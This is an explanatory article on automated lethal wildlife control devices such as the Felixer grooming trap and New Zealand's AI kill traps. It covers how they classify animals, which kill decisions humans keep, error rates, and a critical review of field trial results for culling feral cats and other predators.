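# Automated lethal wildlife control devices and human oversight of killing decisions

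## What are these devices, and which part of the killing do they decide?

Automated lethal wildlife control devices detect an animal, identify its species, and kill it or give it a lethal dose of poison, without a person approving that particular death. Most target introduced mammals: feral cats (unowned cats that live in the wild without depending on people), foxes and wild dogs in Australia, and rats, stoats and possums in New Zealand. Others target starfish and lionfish under water, or use lasers against flying insects. The Felixer, an Australian machine, sprays poison gel onto a passing cat, which swallows the gel when it licks its fur. Machines that work this way are called grooming devices. New Zealand's AI traps kill the animal on the spot. In a closely related group of devices, a person takes the last step. Remotely triggered pig traps, for instance, send a picture and stay open until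 somebody presses a button.

Van Wynsberghe and Donhauser (2017) found almost no discussion of environmental robots when they surveyed the robot ethics literature in *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots*. They proposed the word "ecobots" for robots that themselves play a part in an ecosystem, for example by replacing a predator. They also borrowed an engineering standard's definition of a service robot, which ranges from partial autonomy, where a person and the robot interact, to full autonomy, where no person actively intervenes. Wildlife devices include both partially and fully autonomous machines.

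### Why wildlife managers want them

The older tools are traps, guns and poison bait, and they take a lot of work. On Waiheke, a New Zealand island where a local project is trying to remove every stoat (a small, weasel-like predator), staff visit a network of around 1,800 box traps at least once a fortnight, according to Predator Free NZ's *Can AI help catch the last stoat?* The remaining stoats are those that have avoided the traps. Charlton's *The Sentinel Bait Station* notes that a conventional bait station holds a single bait, so someone has to replace it daily where foxes keep arriving. Some cats avoid baits and are also hard to trap or shoot, and the Centre for Invasive Species Solutions' *Feral cat management tool* suggests the Felixer may help control them.

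On steep or roadless ground, managers in New Zealand drop bait from aircraft. The bait contains 1080 (sodium fluoroacetate), a poison that both countries use against mammals. The body converts 1080 into fluorocitrate. The review *Fluoroacetate in plants* explains that fluorocitrate stops cellular respiration by binding to an enzyme that cells need to release energy. According to the Australian Pesticides and Veterinary Medicines Authority (APVMA), vomiting, anxiety and shaking commonly begin about half an hour after a mammal swallows 1080, though the delay can reach 20 hours, and the poisoning can be fatal.

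Both methods kill some animals unintentionally. Ross and Eason (2021) report in *Sodium Fluoroacetate (1080) in Relation to Its Use in New Zealand Revisited* that researchers followed 222 marked kea, a threatened mountain parrot, through 19 aerial operations, and 24 died or disappeared. Thirteen of the operations killed none of these birds. In a separate comparison, 84% of kea nests succeeded where 1080 had reduced the predators, against 12% where it had not. Government records reported by the NZ Herald list 16 kiwi killed or seriously injured by traps between 2008 and 2024. New Zealand has more than 100,000 traps of one government-designed series in kiwi habitat.

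Sixteen birds in sixteen years is a small toll, even allowing for some that nobody found, so a trap that spared every kiwi would save few directly. The bigger benefit is probably that managers could set selective traps where they now hesitate to set any, such as on the private land on Waiheke where people keep pets.

### The working sequence

Nearly all of these devices follow the same six steps: attract, sense, classify, decide, deliver and record. The Sentinel Bait Station, an Australian prototype for wild dogs and foxes, is a convenient example because Charlton describes each step in detail.

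*Attract.* Something brings the animal within range. Charlton relied on bait and on placement beside a well-used animal track. Felixers can play sounds that draw cats, and traps usually hold food or scent. A machine that can operate for half a year is of little use if its lure goes stale in a week, so New Zealand's Department of Conservation is paying for lures that stay fresh for months, as its *Predator Free 2050 science and innovation* describes.

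A heat-and-motion sensor wakes the Sentinel's computer when something warm moves within about 15 metres, and the camera takes ten pictures, one second apart. Other devices add lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

The pictures go to a classifier, a program that assigns what a device senses to a class such as "cat" or "not cat". The Sentinel's classifier is a neural network trained on labelled photographs of target and non-target species. The target is the species an operator wants to kill, and a non-target is any other animal, person or object that the device encounters. The network scores each picture from 0 to 100% for the presence of a dog or fox.

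The computer triggers the device when that score reaches a confidence threshold set by a person. Charlton set the Sentinel's threshold low, at 5%, to avoid missing dogs. Users of the Multi-trap, a New Zealand AI trap, usually set theirs near 95%, and an animal's score must reach it three separate times. The two figures do not measure relative caution, because scores from different classifiers do not share a scale. Still, as one would expect, the higher threshold is on the kill trap, whose strike cannot be undone, while the Sentinel only offers a bait that it can withdraw.

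To deliver a bait, the Sentinel's camera signals by radio to a dispenser a few metres away. A carousel then turns to expose the bait, which appears on average 9.8 seconds after the first movement in front of the camera. If no animal takes the bait within 120 seconds, the carousel closes again. A Felixer instead fires a gel containing 8 milligrams of the poison 1080.

Some of these devices record what happens. An infrared beam can register whether the bait has gone. The Felixer photographs every animal that crosses its detection beam, including those it does not fire at. These records allow a photo-only mode, in which the device logs what it would have done but does not fire.

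In an eight-day field trial at two desert sites in South Australia, the Sentinel offered non-toxic bait to wild dogs 19 times, and the dogs took it seven times. A bait dispenser therefore kills only if the animal takes the bait. A grooming device leaves the animal less choice, because a cat with gel on its fur will almost always lick it off.

### Three decisions in one killing

Killing an animal with a device involves three choices about which species to kill and where, which individual animal to strike, and when. People who say that a machine "decides to kill" treat these as one choice, but ordinary pest control has separated them for as long as people have set traps.

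With a snap trap, a person chooses the target species and the place by picking the trap's size, bait and site. Which individual is killed, and when, depends on which animal steps on the plate. In *Traps for killing stoats (Mustela erminea)*, Warburton, Poutu and colleagues (2008) describe ways to exclude other species. A mesh baffle with offset holes keeps larger animals out of the tunnel, and raising the trap keeps out those that live on the ground. These measures work poorly against rats, which are small enough to go wherever a stoat goes, and no kill trap is wholly specific to one species.

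Kill traps also operate unattended. New Zealand changed its law in 1999 so that people could leave them set for long periods, and the conservation department began leaving its standard stoat trap, the Fenn trap, for up to a month between checks. The change rested on the assumption that kill traps kill quickly. When Warburton and colleagues tested the Fenn trap, eight of nine stoats were still conscious after five minutes. The department developed replacements, which passed testing. Unattended killing by a mechanism that nobody had properly tested is therefore an old practice that did not depend on computers.

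A person who lays poison bait chooses the target species and the area, but which animal dies, and when, depends on which animal eats the bait. This may happen much later, since some baits for dogs stay toxic for several months in dry conditions, according to the Western Australian Department of Primary Industries and Regional Development's *1080 characteristics and use* (2022). Baits can spare other species because of the poison's chemistry or the way those species feed. Many native animals in Western Australia tolerate 1080 because local plants contain the same compound. *Assessing Risks to Non-Target Species during Poison Baiting Programs for Feral Cats* describes cat baits that hold the poison in a hard capsule, which animals that gnaw their food tend to spit out.

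With a species-recognising device, a person still chooses the species and the place and sets the threshold, but the classifier's output determines which animal within range the device strikes, and when. Earlier self-resetting traps could select animals only crudely. One type switched off during the day to spare native birds, RNZ (2025) reported, although some native parrots are also active at night. The Multi-trap's software checks whether the animal is in the right position for a quick kill before the trap strikes.

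Selecting animals by recognition is new. Helen Blackie, who leads research at the Multi-trap's maker, told Predator Free NZ that the long-standing goal was to do without conventional trap barriers and have the technology identify whatever is interacting with the trap. An open design also helps attract trap-shy predators, according to the Department of Conservation. However, a baffle lowers the risk that a kiwi will reach the plate, though it does not remove it, and without one the classifier has to provide that protection.

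With a remotely triggered trap, a person makes all three choices, and the equipment supplies a picture and a gate. Live-capture traps fall in between. They catch an animal with nobody present, and a person later frees or kills it. According to the Department of Conservation's *Live capture trapping*, New Zealand law normally requires someone to inspect these traps within 12 hours after sunrise each day. The department also funds thermal cameras that identify predators and notify staff without killing them.

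Much of the dispute over whether machines make killing decisions comes from using the word "decision" for three different choices: what kind of target to attack and where, which individual to attack, and when. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention, triggered by sensors that may measure something as simple as weight. Landmines meet this definition, and a stoat trap would too if its targets were people. The paper maintains that a human always makes the decision to attack, while the ICRC also acknowledges that the user neither chooses nor knows the specific target or the exact time. These positions are consistent because the human decision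 covers only the kind of target and the place.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons have a shorthand for how close a person stands to each use of force, and it carries over to animals with little change. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out three levels, and DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, still uses much the same ones. For wildlife devices they come to this:

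- Human in the loop: a person must approve each kill or capture before it happens.
- Human on the loop: the device acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- Human out of the loop: the device acts by itself and people learn of it afterwards, if at all.

A remotely triggered trap has a human in the loop, while a snap trap and a Multi-trap in the forest, which needs no network connection, have the human out of the loop. Human Rights Watch warns that at the middle level, where a human is nominally on the loop, very limited supervision in effect puts the human out of it. Speed alone can have the same effect. The Multi-trap responds within fractions of a second, so a person watching a live picture could not stop a strike that had begun.

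Reardon-Smith (2025), in *The bush turkey among the cats*, objects to the phrase "out of the loop" on different grounds. Reardon-Smith, an anthropologist who spent time with Felixer operators, watched a ranger in the Queensland rainforest scrape the earth flat with a shovel before setting up the machine. The same ranger had fitted a larger solar panel and put down artificial grass to stop mud splashing the sensors. Operators commonly run the device in camera-only mode for months, until it stops mistaking other animals for cats. A parks employee complained, "Everyone wants the output, but no one wants to train the algorithm." This is good evidence that automation does not eliminate the labour, but it does not show that a person approves each kill. All that work goes into choosing the place and improving the classifier, and the ranger may be days away when the gel hits a cat. "The loop" here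 means the individual strike, so the Felixer's operators are outside it.

### Measuring the errors

Because no person approves each strike, it matters a great deal how often the device misses a target or strikes something else. In a hypothetical example, a device meant for cats records 1,000 passes.

| What passed | Device acted | Device did nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 40 | 10 | 50 |
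| Anything else | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of target-animal passes on which a device acts (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of non-target passes on which it does nothing (931 of 950, or 98%). Precision is the share of its strikes that hit the target species (40 of 59, or 68%). A device with 98% specificity can still hit the wrong species in nearly a third of its strikes, because non-target animals pass it far more often. Lowering the threshold at which the device acts makes it strike more cats but usually more non-target animals too, and raising it does the reverse.

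In the field, dogs were present on 30 occasions and the Sentinel offered bait on 19 of them, a sensitivity of 63%. Charlton gives 68%, which does not match the counts. The device offered no bait on 101 of the 105 occasions without a dog, a specificity of 96%, and 19 of its 23 offers went to dogs, a precision of 83%. The dispenser itself triggered two of the four mistaken offers, vegetation triggered one and a person triggered the other.

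An earlier test on 250 stored pictures had produced a higher specificity, 99%, but a sensitivity of only 11%. Sensitivity was probably higher in the field partly because the classifier had ten pictures to score per visit instead of one. The stored-picture result shows that specificity alone can mislead, because a device can avoid striking the wrong animal by hardly ever acting.

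## How does the Felixer recognise and poison a cat, and what did its trials find?

A Felixer is a solar-powered box that stands beside a track, fence or creek bed and fires poison across it at passing cats and foxes. The Australian ecologist John Read founded Thylation, the company that develops it. Cats prefer hunting to scavenging, so poison bait works poorly on them when live prey is plentiful. The Felixer does not depend on the cat being hungry, because the cat only has to walk past.

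### Four beams and a camera

The earlier models recognised a cat with infrared lidar beams rather than a picture. *Target Specificity of the Felixer Grooming "Trap"* (Read, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) describes four beams that point across the track. Two activation beams run side by side at the height of a cat's body. One blocking beam passes above a cat's back and another runs near the ground.

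The Felixer targets an animal that breaks both activation beams at once without breaking the upper blocking beam. The animal may break the lower beam only as briefly as a cat's legs would, as Rickards, Read and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is the Felixer cat control device safe for marsupial carnivores?* People, cars and upright kangaroos break the upper beam. Wombats and possums have low bellies, which should block the lower beam for too long. In the 2017 version, a target had to be 23 to 46 centimetres tall and more than 25 centimetres long, with more than 6 centimetres of clearance under its belly.

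The program also checks speed and angle. A walking cat or fox usually takes between a quarter of a second and just over half a second to get from one activation beam to the other, while kangaroos and wallabies are typically slower or faster. The distances the two beams measure to the animal must also be within 30 centimetres of each other, which happens only when it crosses side-on. The gel then lands on the flank, where the cat can lick off a full dose.

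The Felixer takes about 150 milliseconds to classify an animal and less than 40 to trigger. The gel leaves at 60 metres per second, so it covers the maximum range of 4 metres in about 70 milliseconds. A cat walking at 5 kilometres an hour moves roughly 15 centimetres between the program's decision and the impact.

The beams register only shapes and distances, so the ground in front of the device affects how accurately it identifies animals. In the 2017 tests, most of the wallabies misidentified as cats had walked past a single unit, where a rock obstructed the lower beam. Operators therefore clear and level the strip in front of the device, and often use branches to steer animals across it at the right angle.

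Operators can choose a targeting mode. Conservative mode applies extra checks on height, speed and leg movement, which make the device less likely to target other animals but more likely to miss cats. Standard mode relaxes those checks. Model 3.2, the newest in the published trials, adds a camera and an image classifier.

### Why the dose spares some native animals

Each dose now contains 8 milligrams of 1080 in about 2 millilitres of gel, down from 12 milligrams in the first field trials. Toxicologists compare poisons by the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals given it. For an average feral cat of 4.4 kilograms, the LD50 is about 1.5 milligrams, according to Wayne, Chambers and colleagues (2023) in *Felixer™ grooming trap trial, 2020–23*. A cat takes in that much by licking off a fifth of the gel. A woylie, a 1.35-kilogram marsupial that resembles a very small kangaroo, would have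 to swallow the contents of 19 cartridges to reach its own LD50.

Native animals owe this tolerance to local plants that contain 1080, and it varies greatly from place to place. For the tammar wallaby, Wayne and colleagues use a Western Australian LD50 of 9.4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas Read and colleagues, working in South Australia, list 0.30. For brushtail possums, the two figures are 117.5 and 0.67. The tammar in Read and colleagues' table is slightly more sensitive than the cat, whose LD50 is 0.40. Their argument that kangaroos and wallabies are insensitive enough to 1080 for the Felixer not to affect them therefore cannot be right for the tammar. Eastern grey kangaroos are just as vulnerable, with an LD50 of 0.29 in the figures Rickards and colleagues use.

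If an animal lacks tolerance to the poison, its safety depends on whether the sensors distinguish it from a cat and whether it licks off the gel. Native species probably groom less thoroughly than cats, but Rickards and colleagues think this still needs research.

### The first trials

Read and other researchers tested forerunners of the Felixer on penned animals, and those trials, published in 2014, supplied the body measurements that define a target. For the 2019 paper, the team placed two feral cats, one at a time, in a pen with a Felixer and video cameras. Both cats lay motionless within six hours of the firing, and the researchers retrieved them dead within ten hours. The cameras recorded no signs of distress, but two cats are too few to show how humane the method is.

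*Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) cites these two papers as showing that six of seven penned cats died. That figure is hard to trace, because the 2019 paper reports six or seven probable deaths but only two of them in a pen.

Read and colleagues also tested recognition at five South Australian sites, with four Felixers at each for 50 to 120 days. The machines classed 54 of 66 cat passes as targets, a sensitivity of 82%, along with all five foxes. They wrongly classed 21 of 218 tammar wallabies, 8 of 189 kangaroos, 11 of 62 poultry and 2 of 25 dogs as targets, but none of the 269 people who passed.

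In *Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats*, Moseby, McGregor and Read (2020) tested whether the device could reduce a cat population. For six weeks in 2018, they ran 20 Felixers at Arid Recovery, a fenced reserve in the South Australian desert, in a 2,600-hectare paddock that cats could not enter from outside. They compared it with an adjacent 3,700-hectare paddock that had cats but no Felixers.

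The machines fired at 33 of 43 passing cats (77%) and at none of the 1,024 other animals, people and objects that passed. The estimated density of cats fell from 1.84 to 0.64 per square kilometre, or from about 48 animals to 17. Cat tracks declined by 73% in the treated paddock and stayed stable in the neighbouring one. After the machines fired at 16 recognisable cats, cameras never recorded any of them again.

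A professional shooter later killed the 19 remaining cats, which provided the best check on the trial's results. Adding the 33 firings and one natural death gives a starting population of 53, close to the modelled 48. Researchers can rarely count the survivors so directly in wildlife studies, and these results are hard to explain unless the Felixers killed most of the cats.

The conditions were favourable, though, because no cats could replace the dead ones and cat density was far higher than the 0.2 to 0.7 per square kilometre typical of natural Australian habitat. The researchers also used one Felixer for every 130 hectares, which they thought might be unrealistic over large areas. Four machines never recorded a cat, and another four accounted for 57% of activations.

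Installing the 20 Felixers took 18 hours of labour, and they killed nearly two cats for each of those hours. Trapping and shooting just outside the site removed 0.09 cats per hour. The Felixer figure leaves out the price of the machines, so their real advantage is smaller than the difference between these rates.

In a shorter trial on open farmland on Kangaroo Island, off the South Australian coast, six Felixers operated for 21 days across about 1,180 hectares and fired at 13 cats. Eight of those cats wore tracking collars, and all eight died between 1 hour 41 minutes and 25 hours 23 minutes after being fired at. Wayne and colleagues, who summarise the trial, report that estimated cat density fell by about 43%, even though faults had disabled some units.

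Cage traps also did well on the island. Landscape South Australia's *Successful toxic trial of grooming traps complete* mentions a landowner who caught seven cats with four cage traps in eleven nights. That is a higher rate per device per night than the Felixers achieved, but someone has to check each cage every day and kill any cat inside.

### Devils, quolls and the limits of a silhouette

Tasmania was a harder test because it has native carnivores about the size of a cat. Rickards and colleagues ran Felixers in photo-only mode at nine Tasmanian field sites, one site in New South Wales and two wildlife sanctuaries. At the sanctuaries, the machines recorded many passes by animals of known age in a short time. Across all sites, they recorded 4,376 passes by identifiable vertebrates.

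The team had expected trouble with quolls, which are spotted, cat-like marsupials, but the program classed only one of 507 passes by spotted-tailed quolls as a target, and none of the 154 by eastern quolls. Quolls have short legs and usually bound, so they tend to trip the lower beam or break the activation beams in the wrong pattern.

The program misidentified Tasmanian devils, which are endangered, much more often, classing them as targets in 23.1% of their 528 passes. The rate for cats was 48.1%, only about twice as high, so the device did not reliably distinguish the two species. Wombats also triggered it in 3 of 25 passes, although the lower beam should have excluded them.

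A devil that the Felixer mistakes for a cat may survive the poison. The dose that kills half of devils (the LD50) is 4.2 milligrams per kilogram, and even a newly independent youngster of about 2.5 kilograms would have to swallow slightly more than one full cartridge to reach it. Smaller doses still kill some devils, and can cause seizures or leave a devil unable to defend itself. Rickards and colleagues concluded that the devices needed better recognition or careful timing and placement before anyone could use them safely among devils. In the meantime, they suggested using them on islands without devils.

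The machines had run almost entirely in the less cautious mode. Conservative mode might have spared more devils, but there were too few passes in that mode to tell.

### Four forests with no fence

Between 2020 and 2023, Wayne and colleagues tested the lidar-only Model 3.1 in the jarrah forests of south-western Australia. They hoped to cut cat numbers by at least 60% in areas of about 14,000 hectares, using up to eight Felixers in each. Their simulations suggested that so few machines could reach every resident cat within eight weeks.

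The sensors rarely misidentified local wildlife. In conservative mode they misidentified one of 4,296 animals, a tammar wallaby. In standard mode they misidentified 28 of 3,733, mostly woylies, which tolerate 1080 extremely well. They did not misidentify any chuditch, the western species of quoll, in 503 passes.

Cats were harder to hit than the simulations had assumed. When loaded with poison, the machines identified 31% of passing cats as targets in conservative mode and 42% in standard mode. In photo-only mode, the figures were 52% and about two-thirds. Wayne and colleagues suspect the gap arises because an easily recognised cat can be counted repeatedly in photo-only mode, but dies the first time when the cartridges are live. If so, photo-only trials overstate how well a Felixer will perform when loaded with poison. Some of these percentages are based on fewer than 20 passes.

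Over trials of roughly 10 to 15 weeks, the Felixers targeted 4, 4, 17 and 5 individual cats in the four areas. Most of these probably died. Cameras later recorded only one of seven recognisable cats that the devices had hit, and the gel had struck that cat in the face.

To measure the effect on the cat population, the team compared cat detections on about 50 cameras over the 28 days before and after each deployment. They did the same in a similar forest without active Felixers.

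| Trial | Change in cat detections with Felixers | Change at the reference site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −23% | +43% |
| 2 | +3% | +19% |
| 3 | −49% | −44% |
| 4 | +4% | −18% |

In the third trial, cat detections fell by 49% after the Felixers had hit 17 cats, but they fell almost as much at the reference site, where no machine was operating. Without that comparison, the trial would have looked like a clear success. Only the first trial produced a statistically significant difference, and most of that came from an increase at the reference site. Cat activity in these forests evidently varies a good deal for reasons unconnected with the Felixers.

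Wayne and colleagues think that new cats quickly moved into the vacated territories. In a summary for managers, *Felixer™ grooming trap trials for conservation in the jarrah forest*, Wayne, Maxwell and colleagues (2023) report early indications that Felixers can remove a substantial proportion of the cats present. That fairly describes the removal of individual cats, but cat activity did not measurably fall in three of the four trials.

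Elsewhere in the state, Peel-Harvey Catchment Council (2023) ran a photo-only trial in and around Dryandra Woodland, where the Felixers photographed cats more often than any other animal. The council estimated that 36 to 70 individual cats were passing the devices, which gives some idea of how many replacement cats farmland can supply to a neighbouring reserve.

### Thirty months in Sturt National Park

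The longest of these trials ran from March 2021 to August 2023 among the dunes of far north-western New South Wales. Pedler and colleagues recorded 4,642 trap-nights, counting each device set for one night as one trap-night. They first placed up to five Felixers outside two fenced reserves from which managers had removed all cats and foxes, then up to nine in a partly fenced area of 10,400 hectares. Managers keep a few cats in that area so that predation will favour reintroduced marsupials that are better at avoiding them. The team also twice took Felixers into one of the reserves to hunt a single intruding cat.

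The Felixers fired at 292 of 1,144 passing cats, a sensitivity of 26%. For most of the trial, the state's parks service allowed only conservative mode, in which they fired at 20% to 23% of cats. In standard mode, they fired at 40% to 43%. The new AI model fired at 44% of 123 cats.

There were too few passes to distinguish the AI model's result from standard mode's. Pedler and colleagues describe both as major improvements, but nearly all of the gain came from relaxing the rules on the existing machines. They expect the AI model, which was an early version, to improve with further training.

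Sensitivity per pass understates a Felixer's chance of eventually hitting a cat, because cats often return. If each pass had an independent one-in-four chance of making the Felixer fire, it would hit about two-thirds of cats within four passes. But passes are not independent. One of the intruders was so small that the beams kept missing it, and the machines photographed it six times before one fired on the seventh pass.

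#### Mistakes

The Felixers fired at something other than a cat or fox in 11 of 17,425 recorded events. They hit eight red kangaroos, one euro (another kind of kangaroo), a bilby and a tumbleweed rolling through a dust storm. That is a specificity of 99.93%, but roughly one firing in 28 was a mistake. The kangaroos had all been moving slowly on four legs, which brought them below the upper beam.

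The Felixer mistakenly fired at 2.25% of passing kangaroos in standard mode and 0.41% in conservative mode. A red kangaroo would need at least ten cartridges to reach its LD50, so probably none of the kangaroos was harmed. A bilby, a burrowing marsupial of about a kilogram, would need only one and a half.

The AI model fired at no non-target animals, but it ran for only 601 trap-nights. The older models' error rate would produce one or two mistakes on average over that many trap-nights, and none about a quarter of the time. The result is encouraging but does not yet show that the AI model is more accurate.

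#### What happened to the cats

A Felixer firing does not always kill the cat. Pedler and colleagues recorded nine firings at cats wearing satellite collars, and six of the cats died. One cat survived because a sticking latch released the gel too slowly, and another because a software fault delayed the shot by 60 milliseconds, so it missed. The cause of the third failure is unknown. Two of the three survivors died after a later firing.

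The four cats with usable timing data stopped moving 1.5 to 7 hours after the shot, 3.4 hours on average. All six carcasses lay above ground, 230 to 700 metres from the machine, where scavengers could reach them. Half had no visible gel left on their fur, and only laboratory tests confirmed the poison. Pedler and colleagues call for tests of how much 1080 remains in and on such carcasses, and advise caution near houses and public areas.

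In the partly fenced area, the team knew that 24 of the 190 firings had failed to kill. Operators caused 18 of these failures by not loading enough cartridges, so the machine made a loud noise but released no gel. The true number of failures is probably higher, since nobody could follow most of the cats.

One collared male cat survived three firings. A faulty Felixer shot at him in May and July 2022, and another unit shot at him that August. He then disappeared from the cameras for more than a year before reappearing in February 2024. That May, an AI model of the Felixer fired at him, and the researchers found his body three weeks later, 510 metres away.

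#### Faults and costs

The three models lost an average of between 15% and 18% of their available nights to faults. Latches seized in the dust, batteries failed, and charging connectors and solar panels had problems. Every unit went back to the manufacturer at least once. In the Western Australian forests, the loss was 9% overall but 30% in the first live trial, when software faults, weak winter sunlight and damage during a battery change all occurred.

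Thylation issued 11 software upgrades during the Sturt trial, and some faults became rarer. For now, Pedler and colleagues recommend the machines for valuable sites with enough trained staff to look after them. The need for staff is a considerable qualification, because the device's main attraction is that it works unattended.

Pedler and colleagues estimate that running Felixers in the partly fenced area cost AUD 219 per day. This came to AUD 274 per cat in July 2023, when the machines fired at 24 cats, and AUD 597 per cat in August, when they fired at 11. A professional shooter with a thermal scope and a drone cost AUD 299 per cat over five nights that August and AUD 571 in October, when cats were scarcer. They conclude that the two methods cost about the same.

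This comparison favours the Felixer because July was an unusually good month. Dividing the full cost of that deployment, AUD 112,997, by its 190 firings gives about AUD 595 each. That still counts every cat fired at as removed, and leaving out the 24 known failures raises the figure to about AUD 680. At Sturt, the Felixer was probably more expensive than the shooter, and it was also slower, since the shooter's August bill implies about 38 cats in five nights. However, some of the Felixer's cost came from faults that later models may not have, and it works all year and in any weather.

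The financial case for Felixers was stronger in the hunt for the small intruder. Deploying them cost AUD 8,210, while staff time for the whole operation, including cage and leghold traps and night shooting, cost about AUD 30,000. A Felixer killed the cat 30 days after its discovery, though the other methods may have helped by keeping it moving. The second intruder apparently climbed back out after meeting a detection dog, and the Felixers never recorded it.

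### Cats that avoid the machine

A Felixer cannot poison a cat that avoids walking past it, however accurate its classifier is. At Arid Recovery, separate cameras recorded ten cats that came near Felixers but never entered their beams. Tracks at Sturt showed that the small intruder had gone around the machines several times.

Ryan-Schofield, Read and colleagues (2024) studied how cats avoid Felixers in *Evasive invasives?* The Wildlife Society's *Overcoming cats' phobias can help save other wildlife* describes how they placed Felixers without poison along a fence that cats patrol for prey, with cameras on either side. Some cats avoided the devices at first, and capture and collaring made avoidance significantly more likely. According to Pedler and colleagues, up to 40% of the collared cats were averse at first, roughly double the rate among uncollared cats. The cats' fear generally faded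 with time.

Collared cats provide the best evidence of what happens after a firing, but they are unusually wary and so lead researchers to underestimate how many cats will come within range. Arid Recovery had the same problem, because two of its six collared cats seemed to avoid the Felixers.

Cats may also learn to avoid Felixers, which is different from fearing a new object. After an unloaded Felixer fired at one collared male at Sturt, satellite fixes placed him near Felixers over the next nine months, but none photographed him again. This would be expected if the bang had taught him to stay away, though one animal is weak evidence. Leaving a Felixer unloaded may therefore do more harm than losing one night of poisoning, because a cat it fires at could learn to avoid every Felixer.

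At Arid Recovery, the Felixers fired at a roughly constant rate for six weeks while the cat population fell by almost two-thirds. Moseby and colleagues take this as a sign that uncollared cats were not avoiding the devices. It also fits the later finding that cats' fear fades, since each remaining cat must have become more likely to trigger a device over time. The concern is with the last few cats in an eradication, which may already have survived several other methods. Ryan-Schofield and colleagues recommend hiding the devices well and leaving them in place for much longer.

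### Does it leave fewer cats?

Killing cats reduces their number only if more die than are born or move in. At Sturt, cameras in the partly fenced area with Felixers recorded 19.1 cats per 100 trap-nights over the final year, compared with 45.7 in the adjacent open park. Pedler and colleagues conclude that the Felixers appear to have reduced cat activity, but acknowledge that they had one treated area, one comparison area and no replication.

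The trial had only one area of each kind, so any lasting difference between the two could produce the same gap. Fences along much of the treated area's boundary slowed the arrival of cats, while the open park had no such fencing. Felixers had also operated along the park's edge during the first year, so it was not an untouched comparison.

Cat activity in the area did not clearly drop after the Felixers were deployed. Cameras there recorded 15 to 26 cats per 100 trap-nights in late 2021, before the deployment, and the later average of 19.1 falls inside that range. The Felixers may well have prevented an increase, since small mammals became abundant in 2023 and cats usually follow their prey. The fence could also explain the difference, and this design cannot separate the two explanations.

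New cats quickly replaced those that were poisoned. The area held about 36 cats at the density estimated in late 2021, yet the Felixers fired at cats there 190 times over the next 17 months. Some of those firings failed or hit the same cat twice, but most of the cats targeted must have been born or have arrived during the trial.

Together, the field trials suggest that the Felixer's results depend on how densely managers place the machines and how easily new cats can get in.

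| Trial | Area | Hectares per Felixer | Barrier to new cats | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arid Recovery | 2,600 ha | 130 | Complete fence | Density down by about 65% |
| Kangaroo Island | 1,180 ha | 200 | Open farmland | Density down by about 43% |
| Sturt | 10,400 ha | At least 1,160 | Partial fence | Detections 58% lower than outside |
| Western Australian forests | About 14,000 ha each | At least 1,750 | None | Significant relative fall in one of four trials |

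The trials also differ in who ran them. Read is an author of the Arid Recovery and Sturt papers, and Katherine Moseby, another author of both, holds shares in Thylation through a related company. In the Sturt paper, they declare these interests and state that they took no part in collecting or analysing the Felixer data. The Western Australian report, which Read reviewed but did not co-write, contains the weakest results. Commercial interest is probably not the main reason for the difference in results, because the Western Australian forests also had the fewest machines per hectare and no fences. A replicated trial at high density by an independent team would still be very useful.

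Wayne and colleagues cite a modelling study of Kangaroo Island, which estimated that killing 35% of the cats every year would reduce the population to a tenth of its size within a decade. That gives a rough target for such a trial, though they expect the mainland forests to need a higher rate because new cats keep arriving. ConservationBytes' *Killing (feral) cats quickly (and efficiently)* (2021) treats the Felixer as one of several methods for the island, most useful where shooters struggle to get in.

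The Centre for Invasive Species Solutions says research into using the Felixer to control cats across whole landscapes is still under way. It lists current uses in small areas that hold threatened species and in places where cats funnel through or gather, such as exclusion fences, peninsulas and rubbish tips.

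## How do New Zealand's AI traps decide when to strike?

Predator Free 2050 is New Zealand's programme to eradicate its most damaging introduced predators by 2050. The government launched it in 2016 with seven target species: possums, stoats, ferrets, weasels and three kinds of rat. The current Department of Conservation (DOC) strategy, *Innovate for a predator-free New Zealand* (2026), adds feral cats.

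Eradication means catching every animal, including trap-shy ones like Waiheke's remaining stoats. Volunteers at Hanmer Springs, in the South Island, rented a thermal camera and watched rats sit on top of trap boxes without going in, according to Predator Free NZ's *AI thermal camera gives new insights for better trapping*. One hedgehog showed interest in a trap for a week but never entered.

### The AT520-AI: a classifier that arms the trap

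The AT520-AI is NZ Autotraps' older AT220 trap with a camera added. The AT220 hangs on a tree, strikes any animal that breaks a beam inside it, and then resets itself. It cannot distinguish a rat from a parrot, and its daytime shut-off does not protect parrots that are active at night. RNZ's *Predator trapping using AI* (2025) explains that the Kea Conservation Trust lists the AT220 as unsuitable for kea habitat because it has killed kākā, a related parrot.

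A second company, FTP Solutions, supplies the camera and classifier. Jonathan Clark, a manager there, told Gray, a New Zealand Herald journalist, that a proximity sensor detects movement, the camera takes a burst of pictures, and the classifier processes each one in about a twentieth of a second. By default, the trap arms only when the classifier identifies a target species with 80% certainty, according to Predator Free NZ's *Next-gen traps built for NZ’s toughest terrain*. If it identifies a kea or a weka (a flightless native bird), the whole trap locks for a set period.

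Once armed, the trap fires only when an animal breaks the beam. A bird that the classifier mistakes for a rat is therefore safe unless it also puts its head through the beam. However, the beam is no more selective than before, so if a rat armed the trap and left, a bird that arrived immediately afterwards could set it off. The lock presumably exists partly to prevent this.

#### The evidence on kea

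Southern Lakes Sanctuary, a conservation group around Queenstown, wanted the AT520-AI because the group had no possum trap safe for kea. It put disarmed traps in front of captive kea at a Queenstown wildlife park, and the birds played with them. Haydn Steel of NZ Autotraps said in RNZ's *NZ innovators using artificial intelligence traps in conservation fight against pests* (2025) that the classifier had given every one of more than 2,000 kea images a score of zero for a target species. DOC cleared the trap for kea habitat in December 2024.

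Three months earlier, DOC's own kea specialists had asked for more than this. In *Guidelines for assessing “Kea Safe” pest control tools* (2024), the Kea Recovery Group does not generally endorse safety tests on a single captive population, and strongly prefers to pair them with tests on wild birds. Some captive kea spend unrealistic amounts of time on a new object while others ignore it, and one dominant male can keep five other birds away, so two thousand images may show only a few kea.

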